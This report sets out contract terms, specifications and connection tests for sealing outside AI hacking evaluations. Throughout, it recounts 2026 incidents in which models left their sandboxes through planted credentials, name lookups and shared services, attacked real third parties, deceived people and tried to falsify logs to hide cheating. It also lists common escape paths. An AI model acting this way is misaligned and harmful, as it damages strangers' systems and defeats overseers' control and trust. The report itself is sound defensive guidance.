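The specification should record what each account and credential unlocks, including accounts left over from earlier runs. Mythos 5 got out of Irregular's environment with credentials it found inside the task, so a password planted as a clue needs the same scrutiny as a firewall rule. The vendor should remove any accounts created during a run before starting another.

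The name check has to cover more than the fictional company's exact domain. Irregular reports that one model reached a site whose name was only somewhat similar and found publicly posted credentials there. In UK AISI's trial, a real project matched keywords from the setting. The scenario writer should therefore search for the company, product and staff names wherever a model would look, including web search and public code repositories, and repeat the search before each run. A domain ending in ".test" solves part of the problem because internet standards reserve that ending, so nobody can register it. However, it also reveals that the company is invented, and it doesn't prevent confusion with a real firm that has a similar name.

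Since most of the Claude runs went wrong after the model got stuck, Anthropic asks its partners to confirm that every challenge is solvable in principle. Solving each challenge in practice is safer, starting from the model's own machine, with the network closed and only the credentials and information the model will get. This could have caught a mistake at UK AISI, where a faulty prompt in a number of runs led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task without going out of scope. According to the reader's comment on Schneier's post, runs on the harder range had sometimes used the instructions for the easier one. The institute is now adding checks that its tasks are correctly specified and solvable by the intended route. These checks will not prevent every violation, since some agents went out of bounds even with the right instructions.

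To prevent mistakes like that, the specification should contain the exact prompt and tie it to one version of the environment. Publishing the prompt also lets outsiders judge what went wrong. Schneier, a security technologist, praised UK AISI for including its prompt in the technical report and contrasted this with what OpenAI and Anthropic had released by then.

Every line of the specification also needs a named owner who confirms that it is true of the running system and answers for it if it isn't. Without an owner, each company can assume that the other has dealt with it. The Record quotes a critic named Woodward, who complained that Irregular's account of its repairs gave no dates, no named owners for the corrective measures, and no criteria an outsider could use to verify them. A specification with those three things would give the commissioning organisation something to test.

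### Why a boundary should be an instruction

The statement "You do not have internet access" becomes false as soon as someone leaves a connection open, and it doesn't tell the model what to do if it finds one. The instruction "Do not access the internet" still applies in that case, so a model that connects anyway has broken a rule. That makes the transcript easier for a monitor or a human reviewer to judge.

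Anthropic's replays of the Opus 4.7 incident support giving the model instructions, since a prohibition from the operator stopped it every time. More proof that the company was real barely changed the model's behaviour. With a registration record showing that the company's domain was years old, the model still acted against the company in about 67% of replays, almost the same rate as without the record. Opus 4.7 had already identified the company as real, so only statements about permission made a difference.

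More evidence that the internet was real did little to stop Mythos 5 either. Anthropic replayed the moment when the model was about to commit to uploading its malicious package and added signs of this. The share of replays in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead about 45% of the time with or without them. When a line stated that the host was live on the public internet, the model did not use its original route, but it still looked for a simulated place to upload the package in 22% of replays.

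Reminding Mythos 5 of its scope helped only briefly. It stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder came right before the action, in 55% when one turn separated them, and in none without a reminder. A harness could repeat the scope before every action, but Anthropic has not reported testing this, and a model might learn to ignore a sentence that it sees 1,900 times.

These replays may underestimate how well a clear rule works when it is given from the start, because each began in the middle of an attack and the model's own earlier actions could have pushed it to continue. Anthropic's simulated capture-the-flag exercises are closer to the normal situation. They had a stated scope, but the only solution was outside it. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 33% for Mythos 5.1, 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 12% for Claude Sonnet 5. An automated tester was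 trying to provoke bad behaviour, so the rates in ordinary tests are probably lower. Even so, the measured rates are far too high to rely on a stated scope instead of a closed network.

UK AISI's prompt shows how a partial scope can fail. According to OpenAI, it identified the networks that the agents could attack and named several systems as out of scope, but it did not explain how the agents could use the internet. It also did not forbid deceiving people. The institute believes that clearer instructions might have prevented the behaviour. In Inside AI Policy's *Harvard's Schneier Praises UK AISI's Evaluation of Frontier AI's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Schneier agreed that a better prompt might have avoided that deception, but said that no wording works universally because so much depends on context that the models don't grasp. Better wording closes only the loopholes that someone has thought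 of, so network controls are needed for the rest.

The prompt should therefore cover conduct as well as targets. For a sealed exercise, it could read: "Attack only the machines listed below. Do not access the internet, even if you find that you can. Do not create accounts on outside services, contact anyone or publish anything. If you cannot finish within these limits, use the quit command. You will not lose points for quitting."

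Permission to quit should be there from the start, because it seems to work best early. When the replay started as Anthropic's internal research model lost its target, the model always quit. When the replay started later, while the model was debating whether the internet was real, it quit within ten turns only 40% of the time.

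## What the contract should require

The specification records what both companies believe about the test environment. The contract should state who is responsible if that belief is wrong, and give the commissioning organisation the right to find out in time. ComplexDiscovery's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment, configuration and evidence* points out that public reporting does not disclose the terms of the contracts behind the 2026 tests, so outsiders don't know how the parties divided responsibility or whether the commissioning organisation had that right. The terms proposed here are based on what went wrong in those tests and on the little that developers have published.

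### What the developers have published

Anthropic has published the most about what it asks of outside testers. In August 2026, it asked every organisation that tests its pre-release models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices, including the sealed sandbox, the break-out attempt, the written scope and the live monitor. Anthropic has resumed outside hacking tests under these practices and says it follows them internally.

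Partners who have Claude Mythos 5 for purposes other than evaluation fall between these evaluators and the exempt customers of safeguarded models. Claude Mythos 5 also runs without cyber safeguards, and in August Anthropic was still writing companion practices for these partners.

The practices are a good technical checklist but would make a weak contract. Nearly every sentence is about what partners "should" do, and Anthropic doesn't say whether the commitment is legally binding or what happens if a partner breaks it. The published text sets no deadline for reporting an incident, gives Anthropic no right to inspect the environment or see the network logs, and doesn't specify who pays if a third party is harmed.

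The contract excerpts that OpenAI released in November 2025 cover confidentiality and publication, not isolation. They require outside testers to get written approval before publishing and to keep the terms of the agreement confidential. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) is about designing tests that measure models validly, and it doesn't supply isolation terms either. After the Irregular incident, OpenAI promised to review how it sets expectations for isolation, credentials, monitoring, stop conditions and incident notices, but it does not seem to have published the resulting terms.

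In September, OpenAI set out principles for outside assessors that give developers time to fix problems before publication and let them request redactions (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). In November, it announced that four organisations would work inside the company under protocols that include a secure on-site environment (OpenAI, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*). Those assessors work in the developer's environment, so the arrangement isn't a suitable model for a test on a vendor's machines.

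Google and Meta do not appear to have published an equivalent. Google's Heather Adkins said the company had worked with its partner on "the changes they've now made to their testing processes", according to Eastern Eye's *How did Google’s Gemini end up hacking three real companies?* She did not say what the changes were or whether Google can enforce them.

### Isolation as a warranty

A warranty is a promise that a stated fact is true. The party that gives it is liable if the fact is false, even if that party believed it was true. A warranty suits failures like the one in 2026, when neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew that the connection was open. If a vendor promises only to take reasonable care, the two companies can argue for months about whether it did.

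The warranty also has to define "isolated." If it says only that "tests run in an isolated environment," a vendor could argue that separation from the client's own systems is enough. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler notes that Anthropic has said its evaluations at Irregular ran on dedicated infrastructure, separate from Anthropic's internal systems and customer data. The environment was isolated in that sense even while models were using it to attack third parties.

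Here is the same clause, rewritten so that the commissioning organisation could show a breach:

> The Vendor warrants that, during every run, no machine, account or service in the test environment can exchange data with any system outside it, except the destinations listed in Schedule A. This warranty applies whether or not the Vendor knows of a fault. Before each run, the Vendor will carry out the connection tests in Schedule B from every machine and with every credential, and send the results to the Customer's named engineer. No run may start until the tests have been passed. A single connection to an unlisted destination, shown by either party's records, is a breach even if it causes no harm. If the connection exploited a third-party software flaw that nobody had published before the run, the Vendor is in breach only if it omitted a test or safeguard in Schedule B.

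Under this wording, the early Opus 4.6's first connection to the internet in January would have been a breach in itself, and the transcript would have proved it. The phrase "every machine, account or service" covers all three routes that the Claude models took. According to The Record, the critic Woodward complained that nothing in Irregular's public account of its repairs was "falsifiable by an outside reader". The vague clause has the same defect, whereas a single log entry can show a breach of the new clause.

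The last sentence of the clause treats misconfigurations differently from sandbox escapes. A vendor can fairly guarantee its own settings because it controls them, but it can't guarantee that the software it buys has no undiscovered flaws. OpenAI's models reached Hugging Face after exploiting a previously unknown vulnerability in Artifactory, a program that supplies software packages to closed networks. A vendor asked to accept unlimited liability for such flaws would probably refuse, charge heavily, or sign a promise it couldn't keep. The rewritten clause instead requires the vendor to show that it took the agreed precautions.

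The warranty protects a test only if the hosts approved in Schedule A are safe for the model to reach. The testing firm Frontier Security evaluated Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, in a sandbox that blocked most of the web. ComplexDiscovery reports that the list of approved hosts, meant for maintaining software packages, left GitHub reachable. The model copied the test's repository from GitHub and read the answers. If both parties had approved GitHub in Schedule A, the vendor would have complied with its warranty, but the test would still have been invalid.

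### Inspection, checks and changes

A developer can't see the vendor's firewall, so the contract should include a right to inspect. The commissioning organisation should be able to read the network settings and run its own connection tests, or send someone else to do so, at short notice and while a job is under way. An annual visit would have had little chance of catching a fault that affected a few exercises.

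Vendors can reasonably object to letting the developer inspect the environment, because it contains test questions that the developer could use to prepare its model. Google DeepMind (2026) describes the same conflict over prompts and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and has built a system that keeps each side's secrets from the other. A simpler compromise is usually enough for verifying isolation. The vendor can show the firewall rules and routing without the test questions, or both companies can appoint an independent inspector who sees everything and reports only on the network.

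The contract should require a passed check before every run, and should say "run" instead of "evaluation". In its practices, Anthropic asks partners to verify the sandbox's configuration "before every evaluation begins", but an evaluation can consist of thousands of runs over several days, and a setting can change on the second day. A developer controls access to the model, so it can easily enforce the rule by issuing a key that works for one run, and only after it receives a passing result. A public body that tests somebody else's model may not control the keys, so its contract should require a harness that can't start a run until the check has passed.

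Requiring approval for changes addresses the risk that an environment is altered after it has been checked. Irregular says that its simulation experiments often use different parameters and that environments can change over time. Its deadlines are too short for anyone to approve every edit, so the contract could require approval only for changes to network rules, permitted destinations, credentials, machine lifetimes, the prompt and the model. It could also provide that any of these changes cancels the environment's last passed check.

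The same duties should bind subcontractors, such as a cloud host or a firm that builds some of the tasks. Otherwise the commissioning organisation may have no right to inspect them. No public account blames a subcontractor for the 2026 incidents, so this term is a precaution. But testers do use components from other organisations, as Frontier Security did when it ran its Kimi test on benchmark software from UK AISI. The vendor should name everyone who can change the environment or read its records, get the commissioning organisation's consent before adding anyone, and remain answerable for their mistakes.

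### Records and the right to stop

The contract should require transcripts and network logs to be kept for at least a year, and longer if anyone suspects an incident. Anthropic found its first three incidents because it still had the transcripts. It reviewed 141,006 runs and identified six that had reached real systems. Under a 90-day retention rule, the transcript of a seventh such run, from January, would have been deleted by May, months before anyone looked for it.

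Transcripts and network logs need separate treatment because different companies usually hold them. The vendor's network logs show every connection, including those made by a program that the model left running. The contract should say who owns each record, give both parties access within hours, and forbid either party from deleting its copy while the other is investigating. These terms matter most when a developer has agreed not to store exchanges with the model, since the vendor then has the only transcript. Irregular wants companies to agree on a framework for sharing transcripts before an incident, and the contract is the obvious place to set it out.

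The contract should name who searches the logs for outside connections and how soon after each run, because keeping records isn't enough if nobody reads them. Lowenstein Sandler observes that in both the Anthropic and Hugging Face cases, the party that caused the incident held the main evidence and reviewed it only after an outside event.

Courts may also want the records. In US federal civil cases, Rule 37(e) allows a court to act when a party fails to take reasonable steps to preserve electronic evidence and nobody can restore or replace it. According to ComplexDiscovery, the court must generally find that the loss prejudiced the other side, and it can impose the harshest penalties only if the party intended to deprive the other side of the information. The duty to preserve begins when a party reasonably anticipates litigation, so routine deletion should stop as soon as either company learns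 that a model reached a stranger's system.

The contract should let either party stop runs immediately, without giving reasons or paying a penalty if the alarm proves false. A developer can cut off its model by revoking the vendor's access key, but that leaves the vendor's machines running, along with anything the model has planted on them. The contract should require the vendor to cut off the environment's network access within minutes of a call to a phone line that is always staffed. It should also extend the deadline for results when a run is stopped, because a vendor that would lose money by stopping a run will hesitate to do so.

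### Reporting faults and warning other clients

The reporting deadline should start when the tester first suspects a problem, because confirming it can take days. UK AISI detected the activity in its July test on the 28th and told OpenAI on 3 August. For a test on a pre-release model, 24 hours would be a reasonable limit for a first notice, with details to follow. The contract should also require the developer to report suspected problems, since a customer's review exposed the fault at Irregular.

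A reporting deadline has no effect until someone notices the problem. Google's incidents took place in May, and Irregular told the developers in late July. If Irregular learned of them only in July, it could have met even a one-hour deadline. Finding incidents sooner depends on searching the logs promptly.

The contract should permit the vendor to warn its other clients about a fault, because confidentiality terms can otherwise delay the warning. When several developers share a vendor, a fault that one client finds may also be exposing another client's model. In contract excerpts that OpenAI published in 2025, confidential information includes the outputs of unreleased models and whatever the supplier creates or discovers by using them. The excerpts allow disclosures that a law or court order requires, but contain no exception for an urgent warning to another customer. A cautious lawyer might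 tell a vendor with such a contract to ask the client before warning others.

Confidentiality did not stop Irregular from warning the developers in July, and OpenAI says that Irregular told it about related incidents at other labs. Outsiders don't know what the contracts said or whether any client had to consent. Irregular held its public report until after its customers' statements, "out of respect for their respective processes". Delaying a blog post for this reason does little harm, but a warning can't wait for customers to finish those processes.

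Under this clause, when either party finds an open path, the vendor must, within the same 24 hours, tell every client that has used the same environment or components which versions were affected, since when, and what to search for in the transcripts. The notice need not name the client or model involved. Lowenstein Sandler also advises companies to check whether their own agreements with model providers, evaluation vendors and sandbox platforms require notice when an incident in a vendor's environment reaches them. Most potential victims have no such agreement with Irregular or Anthropic, so the test contract has to create the duty to tell them.

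### What carries over from human penetration testing

Companies have hired people to break into their computers for decades, and the paperwork is well developed. The main American guide is the National Institute of Standards and Technology's SP 800-115, *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (2008). It tells the parties to agree before a test on rules of engagement, which set detailed guidelines and limits and authorize the testers to act within them without asking again. Its template covers the systems the testers may and may not touch, the addresses they will work from, contacts, data handling and the criteria for halting the test, and ends with a signature page.

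European law is stricter for banks. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act requires larger financial institutions to undergo threat-led penetration tests, in which testers imitate real attacks on live systems. Under Article 27, outside testers must carry professional indemnity insurance that covers misconduct and negligence, and provide independent assurance or an audit report on how they manage the risks of the test. A small control team at the bank manages the exercise and can suspend it. The active attack phase lasts at least 12 weeks, while a whole job at Irregular takes two or three days.

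Most of this applies directly to AI red-team contracts, including written limits, criteria for halting the test, a contact who can stop it, and mandatory insurance. A commissioning organisation could start from the American template and attach its environment specification.

A model test can't rely on the tester to obey the rules, as a test by humans can. Human testers normally leave an out-of-scope system alone because they understand the rule and could lose their job or face prosecution. Anthropic's replays show that a model may ignore a limit it read three turns earlier. In a model test, the vendor signs the rules and has to enforce them on the model through the network. A model may also attempt an attack thousands of times, whereas a bank hires one team for one long exercise.

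AI tests also differ from bank tests in who can authorize the attacks. A bank that orders a test owns or controls most of what the testers will attack, so it can consent. In an AI test, the vendor owns all the targets and can easily consent as long as the environment stays sealed, but a model that gets out is attacking systems whose owners never agreed to the test.

### Access that neither party can authorise

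A developer and a vendor can't give each other permission to enter a third party's computer. A clause stating that the model acts "with authorisation" has no effect on a company that has never heard of the test, even if the model finds a valid password. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit held that a website's operator may revoke an outside company's access even where users had willingly shared their passwords, as Mondaq explains. A password that a model finds in a public repository seems an even weaker basis for permission.

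It is unsettled who would be liable. The main US anti-hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, prohibits obtaining information by intentionally accessing a protected computer without authorisation. Alston & Bird (2026) say that a person who knowingly broke into another organisation through an unknown vulnerability would commit a crime, but that the question is more complex for an autonomous agent. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) also treats a company's exposure as an open question. The statute requires intent, as Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue* notes. Nobody has suggested that Irregular or the developers meant to attack the real victims, but they did mean the models to attack something, and it is not yet clear whether that is enough.

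On 4 August 2026, the Ninth Circuit held that Amazon was unlikely to win its Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) claim against Perplexity, an AI company whose agent shops on Amazon's website for customers. The court reasoned that when a customer gives the agent a task, the customer accesses the site and Perplexity does not, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026). Lawyers cited by Ropes & Gray (2026) think much may depend on whether the user's device or the AI itself communicates with the outside server.

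These two ideas apply to different companies in the Claude runs. Anthropic wrote the prompts, so it resembles the user who gave the agent its task. The connections came from Irregular's machines, so Irregular resembles the user whose device contacted the server. Neither comparison is close, because Amazon's customers wanted the agent to visit Amazon and nobody asked Claude to visit the victims. The ruling also concerned a preliminary injunction under American law, and other countries have their own computer crime laws.

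Victims could also sue for negligence. Such a claim would most likely depend on whether the company that "created, tested or deployed" the agent failed to take precautions against foreseeable harm, according to Minnesota Lawyer's *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?* (2026). Foreseeability becomes easier to argue as incidents accumulate, and after the summer of 2026 a vendor would struggle to claim that it could not have foreseen an open connection. It could still dispute how much care the law required. ComplexDiscovery describes outbound network restrictions and continuous monitoring as recognised practice, but not yet a settled legal standard for AI evaluations. A contract that requires such controls helps a company show that it took care, provided it actually used them, but a victim can cite the same contract as evidence that the company skipped a check it had promised to make.

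Lowenstein Sandler suggests that the most immediate legal claim may be a platform's, for breach of its terms, and reports that GitHub confirmed a violation in the UK AISI case. Governments can also sue. California sued OpenAI in November, and its attorney general called the Hugging Face breach one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. That case doesn't concern an outside vendor, but no private contract could have waived the state's claim.

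It is unclear whether any victim of the Irregular tests will bring a claim. Irregular, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta did not answer when Martin asked whether affected organisations were considering legal action or whether law enforcement had been in touch.

### Liability, indemnity and insurance

The contract can settle how the vendor and the developer divide the cost of harm. It should include indemnities, which are promises to cover another party's losses, and make each party responsible for what it controls. The vendor would pay for harm that came through its network settings or its choice of company name. The developer would pay for harm caused by a false prompt or a broken abort command in its own harness. If both approved a dangerous destination, they would share the cost. In most cases several of these faults will coincide, as they did in 2026, so the contract should set a default split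 and let the parties argue over adjustments later.

Commercial contracts often cap a supplier's liability, sometimes at the fees paid. That may be acceptable for late results, but the cap should be much higher or absent for harm to third parties, because the damage is unrelated to the price of the test.

An indemnity from a small vendor is worth only what the vendor can pay, so the contract should also require insurance. The commissioning organisation should read the policy itself to check that it covers harm to third parties from the actions of an autonomous model. An exclusion for deliberate hacking could defeat a claim, since hacking is the purpose of the test. Unread logs could also complicate a claim. Lowenstein Sandler warn that evidence left with the party that caused the harm can affect later questions about who knew of a claim and when.

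None of this gives the victim anything directly, because the victim isn't a party to the contract. The commissioning organisation could promise to pay a victim's reasonable clean-up costs first and recover the vendor's share afterwards. The victim usually can't tell whether the prompt or the firewall was at fault, and shouldn't have to wait while the two companies work it out. The commissioning organisation and the vendor should also agree in advance to give the victim the parts of the transcript and network logs that concern its systems, since it may have no other way to learn what the model took or changed.

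## Checking before the first run that the environment is sealed

Before a model runs in the environment, someone has to try to connect to outside systems from inside it, because the specification only records what the environment should be able to reach, not what it can. The vendor's engineers can do most of this testing, but the commissioning organisation should run the outside server they try to contact, so that it can see any connection that gets out in its own records, even if it has no access to the vendor's firewall.

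### Listing the machines and the ways out

The vendor should take the list of machines from the running system, for instance from the cloud provider's inventory, and compare it with the specification. A list copied from the specification would omit any machine that somebody set up but didn't record. The vendor's list should include every machine the model could control by the end of a successful run: the one where it starts, the ones it has to break into, simulated services such as a mail server, and any machine that starts up partway through.

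The harness needs testing too, because it handles whatever the model writes. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey, describes one such test suite, SandboxEval, which targets an open-source framework for AI safety tests. SandboxEval checks for data leaks, unauthorised file changes and unwanted network access while the framework runs code written by a model.

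The vendor then lists the ways out. Six types cover most environments:

| Path | How data could leave | What the check tries |
|---|---|---|
| Direct connection | A program contacts an internet address | Connect to the outside server, using several kinds of traffic and both versions of the internet protocol |
| Name lookup | The system that turns domain names into addresses passes the question to a server elsewhere | Look up a name in a domain that the commissioning organisation runs |
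| Proxy | An intermediary forwards web requests | Ask each proxy for a page on the outside server |
| Package mirror | An internal copy of a software registry fetches missing items from the internet | Ask for an item that the mirror does not hold |
| Cloud management service | The cloud provider's controls let a machine copy data to storage or change firewall rules | Try to copy a test file to storage that the commissioning organisation owns |
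| The model's own interface | Requests to the model carry data out, and the model may have a web search tool | Call the interface, then ask it to fetch a page from the outside server |

If a path requires a login, the check should try every credential in the environment, since the model may find any of them.

The criteria for passing depend on the environment's design. Inside the sandbox, only a machine that hosts the harness should be able to reach the model's interface, and that machine should reach nothing else. A package mirror contacts its own fixed sources, so a leak through it would appear in the mirror's log and might never reach the outside server.

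Indirect paths are the easiest to miss. In its technical report on the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI says that the tests had no direct internet access, but that this was not enough to isolate them because the models could reach shared services that had their own connections. The vendor therefore has to check what each internal service on the list can contact.

Two months later, on 20 September 2026, a model in an OpenAI training run reached an outside chatbot, although it was supposed to have no access to the live internet. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, OpenAI's proxy blocked the model's direct request, but the model got through a gap in the filtering of name lookups. OpenAI called it the first incident since it strengthened its security after the Hugging Face breach. It has since restricted lookups to approved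 domains and added blocks at two independent layers, either of which would have stopped the model.

This happened in OpenAI's own training and involved no outside vendor, but a vendor's simulated network usually needs name lookups too. The environment would have passed a test of web connections alone, but a name lookup test from the same machine would probably have exposed the gap.

### Reading the settings

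Before testing any path, a reviewer should read the network settings, exported from the running system because design files go out of date. The most important setting is what the firewall does with traffic that no rule covers. If the firewall blocks that traffic, a forgotten rule causes a failed download that somebody will complain about, but if it allows the traffic, a forgotten rule leaves a path open without anyone noticing. Anthropic has set its own computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default.

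The reviewer should also find out who or what can change the network rules. A machine that can't reach the internet but holds a credential for editing the firewall could open a connection with one command. OpenAI is adding controls to prevent the machines that run its models, and any service a model has taken over, from changing their own network boundaries.

Reading the settings can reveal problems that a connection test would miss, such as a rule that opens a path only at night for software updates. But the reviewer has to understand how dozens of rules combine, which the test doesn't require. Both checks take little enough effort to do every time.

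### Trying each path

A small script on each machine then tries each path. It should run once with the model's starting privileges and once as an administrator, since the model may gain administrator access during the exercise.

Every attempt to reach the outside server should carry its own code, such as "machine 7, name lookup, 14:05", so that the engineers can trace anything that arrives there to its source. A public website would be a poor destination because the engineers couldn't see its logs, and a failed connection might only mean that the site was down. The outside server should also have addresses on at least two unrelated networks, in case an old rule blocks one of them.

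If every attempt fails, the environment may be sealed, or the test may be broken. The outside server may have crashed, or somebody may have mistyped its address in the script. To rule out a broken test, the vendor runs the script on an extra machine that has the same software but all six paths open. Laboratories call this a positive control. The script has to detect six leaks. If it detects five, the engineers can use the missing result to identify which part of the test doesn't work. The open machine must stay separate from the test environment and have no model on it. The vendor should delete it afterwards, since it could otherwise become a way out.

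The engineers should then compare the script's results with logs kept outside the environment:

| Script's result | Outside server's log | Firewall's log | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| No connection | Nothing | Blocked | Pass |
| No connection | Code received | Allowed | Leak. Data can leave, though no reply comes back |
| No connection | Nothing | Allowed | Fail. The traffic got through the firewall and was lost further on |
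| Connected | Nothing | Nothing | Something inside answered, perhaps a simulated website. Investigate |
| No connection | Nothing | Nothing | No evidence that the attempt took place. Repeat it |

The second row is the reason to compare logs. A script that waits for a reply will record a one-way leak as a failed connection, even though a model could use that path to send out stolen data.

The logs have to be stored where the model can't edit them, because they will also serve as evidence during the runs. A Mitiga executive makes this point about AI agents in general in TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, and adds that an agent's account of its own conduct should count only as a claim. Mitiga is a security firm with an interest in selling such advice, but OpenAI's experience supports the advice. OpenAI found that its models sometimes tried to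 erase or falsify their outputs and message logs to hide cheating from the automated grader. None of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors read.

### Repeating the check automatically

A passing result is out of date as soon as the environment changes. OpenAI's technical report concludes that it is "not enough to establish security guarantees and invariants once". It says gaps often come from human error, or from several seemingly unrelated changes made over days or weeks. Someone who approves one of those changes may see nothing wrong with it, because the gap opens only in combination with the others. Testing the whole environment catches gaps that reviewing each change separately can miss.

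The check should start automatically before every run, and again after any change to the network, the credentials or the machines. If it fails or doesn't finish, the run should not start. Many vendors build a fresh copy of the environment for each run from a saved template. This removes anything an earlier model left behind, but the check still has to test the copy, because someone may have changed the template or the surrounding network.

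The US standards institute NIST, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA gave similar advice on 16 October 2026, in voluntary practices for training and testing highly capable AI, which they call "super intelligence". According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, the agencies advise organisations to confirm, before restarting any agents after an incident, that the list of permitted destinations, the logging and the shutdown mechanisms work. It makes sense to require the same checks before the first run, since an open path out of the environment is just as dangerous then.

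Each check should leave a record of the environment's version, the settings, the results, and who approved any change. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* suggests testing these records by asking whether a vendor that discovers a fault three months later could tell a customer if that customer's runs used the faulty configuration.

When Anthropic found in August that its first review had missed a set of runs with internet access, it widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A computer scan flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. With a stored isolation check result for each run, Anthropic would have known where to look first.

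### Why trial runs are no substitute

A hundred earlier runs of the exercise without trouble are weak evidence that a vendor's environment is sealed, because a run reveals an open path only if the model happens to find it and somebody notices.

The formula for the risk over many runs, 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*, also gives the chance that *n* trial runs reveal an open path, where *p* is the fraction of runs in which the model uses it. With *p* at 1 in 10,000, the upper limit that Irregular reported, a hundred runs would reveal the problem about 1% of the time. To find how many runs give a chance *c* of revealing it, turn the formula round:

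*n* = ln(1 − *c*) / ln(1 − *p*)

*n* is about 6,900 for an even chance and about 30,000 for a 95% chance. These numbers are minimums because Irregular's figure was "fewer than" 1 in 10,000.

Anthropic's data point to an even larger number. Its first review checked 141,006 runs and found six that had reached and attacked real systems, or about 1 in 23,500. At that rate, it takes about 70,000 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one such run. Some of the runs Anthropic checked may not have had an open connection, so the rate among those that did may have been higher.

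Running 30,000 trials first would take too long. If each lasted ten hours, the low end of the range for the Claude runs that went wrong, they would take 300,000 hours in total, or twelve and a half days with 1,000 running at once. Irregular usually delivers its results in two or three days. Shorter trials wouldn't help, because the incidents usually came late in a simulation.

The formula also assumes that every run has the same chance of going wrong. But a fault may affect only some exercises, and the companies disagree about how many this one affected. Irregular traces all the public disclosures to a single evaluation scenario, while Anthropic says that each of its first three incidents involved a different one. If Irregular is right, no number of trial runs on its other exercises would have revealed the fault. If Anthropic is right, the fault was probably in something that several exercises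 shared. In either case, the vendor has to check every exercise, because a sample could miss a faulty one.

In a trial run, the model may also already be attacking a third party's system by the time anyone notices the leak. A connection test finds any open path it covers on the first attempt, regardless of how the model behaves, and the only machine it contacts belongs to the commissioning organisation.

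### An example with 72 checks

Suppose a vendor has built a simulated company with 12 machines. The model starts on one, and the others are seven office servers, a database server, a mail server, a simulated package registry and a name server. The harness runs outside the sandbox, and the specification permits no outside destinations. Testing six types of path from each machine requires 72 checks, all of which should fail to connect.

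The engineers first run the script on the deliberately open machine, and it detects all six leaks. They then run it on the 12 machines. At ten seconds per check, this takes 12 minutes, or about one minute if the machines run the checks in parallel. All 72 connection attempts fail, so the environment appears to be sealed.

However, the outside server has received the code for the direct connection from the database server. The result is 71 passes and one failure, so no run can start.

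An engineer looks at the database server's settings and finds a second network connection that isn't in the specification. A colleague had added it while building the machine, to download the database software. Afterward, the colleague blocked incoming traffic on that connection, thinking this had closed it, and saved the machine as a template. Outgoing traffic could still leave, but the script recorded a failed connection because the block stopped the replies.

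Deleting the second connection from the running machine would fix the fault for only one run, because the next copy would come from the same template. The engineer therefore removes the connection from the template and builds the environment again. She also adds a rule to the vendor's outer firewall that blocks all outbound traffic from the simulated company, whichever machine sends it.

She then repeats all 72 checks, because the rebuild could have changed any of the machines. All 72 pass, but this proves only that at least one of the two barriers works, since a working outer firewall would hide a fault in the inner settings. To test the barriers separately, she makes a copy of the environment with no model in it and runs the checks with only the inner settings active, then again with only the outer firewall. The three rounds total 216 checks and take 36 minutes when run one after another.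 The vendor needs the two extra rounds only when it changes one of the barriers.

Finally, she looks up which earlier runs used the faulty template and finds 40. The vendor searches the network logs from those runs for traffic from the database server before telling the customer that the fault is gone.

### Barriers that a model could break

A connection test finds paths that somebody left open, like the ones in Irregular's environments. It can't show whether a model could break through a barrier that is set up correctly.

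Whether an environment is sealed depends partly on how strong its barrier is. Many sandboxes are containers, packages of software that run separately but share the host machine's kernel. Docker is the best-known tool for making them. A flaw in the shared kernel can let a program escape its container into the host. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (2026) introduces SandboxEscapeBench, a set of containers with deliberate weaknesses, and recommends treating "plain Docker isolation" as insufficient by default. The weaknesses include wrong settings, excessive privileges and kernel flaws, and the survey that covers SandboxEval reports that capable models can find and exploit them. Because all the weaknesses are well known or planted, the benchmark can't measure how often a model would discover a new one.

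A virtual machine is a stronger barrier than a container. It imitates a whole computer and has its own kernel, so a program that takes over that kernel must still break the software running the virtual machine to escape. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI began requiring virtual machines for high-risk or untrusted model code, with one layer of network controls at the sandbox and a separate one in the surrounding cluster. Anthropic has also moved its high-risk internal hacking tests to stronger isolation. For an outside test with reduced safeguards, a virtual machine and two separate network barriers seem a reasonable minimum.

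Stronger sandboxes don't help if the model can leave through a shared service. OpenAI's models used one such service to reach the internet in May 2026. In late June the models took over the service, and OpenAI took it offline on 5 July. OpenAI blocked the flaws it had found and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. The next day, models reached the internet through the same service again, which OpenAI attributes to a separate, previously unknown flaw. The attack on Hugging Face followed within days.

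A repeat connection test on 7 July would probably have passed, because the known flaws had been fixed. But the service had already failed more than once, and the models under test were good at finding software flaws, so it would have been better to ask whether the tests needed the service at all. OpenAI later removed it from that environment completely. A vendor in the same position should remove the service after the first compromise, even if that means rebuilding some exercises with their software already installed.

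### Having the model try to break out

Anthropic asks its partners to attempt a break-out with the model under test, to find flaws that nobody knows about. The US agencies recommend that both people and AI systems attack the controls before anyone relies on them. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* notes that, under the practices, organisations should expect agents to find and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities frequently.

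The run in which a capable model is asked to escape is also the most dangerous of the engagement, because the prompt tells the model to find a way out, which few models look for in an ordinary test. The agencies therefore limit the use of AI for this purpose to cases where actions outside the permitted scope could not harm critical systems. In an outside test, where the possible victims are strangers, AI should be used this way only if such actions could not harm any real system.

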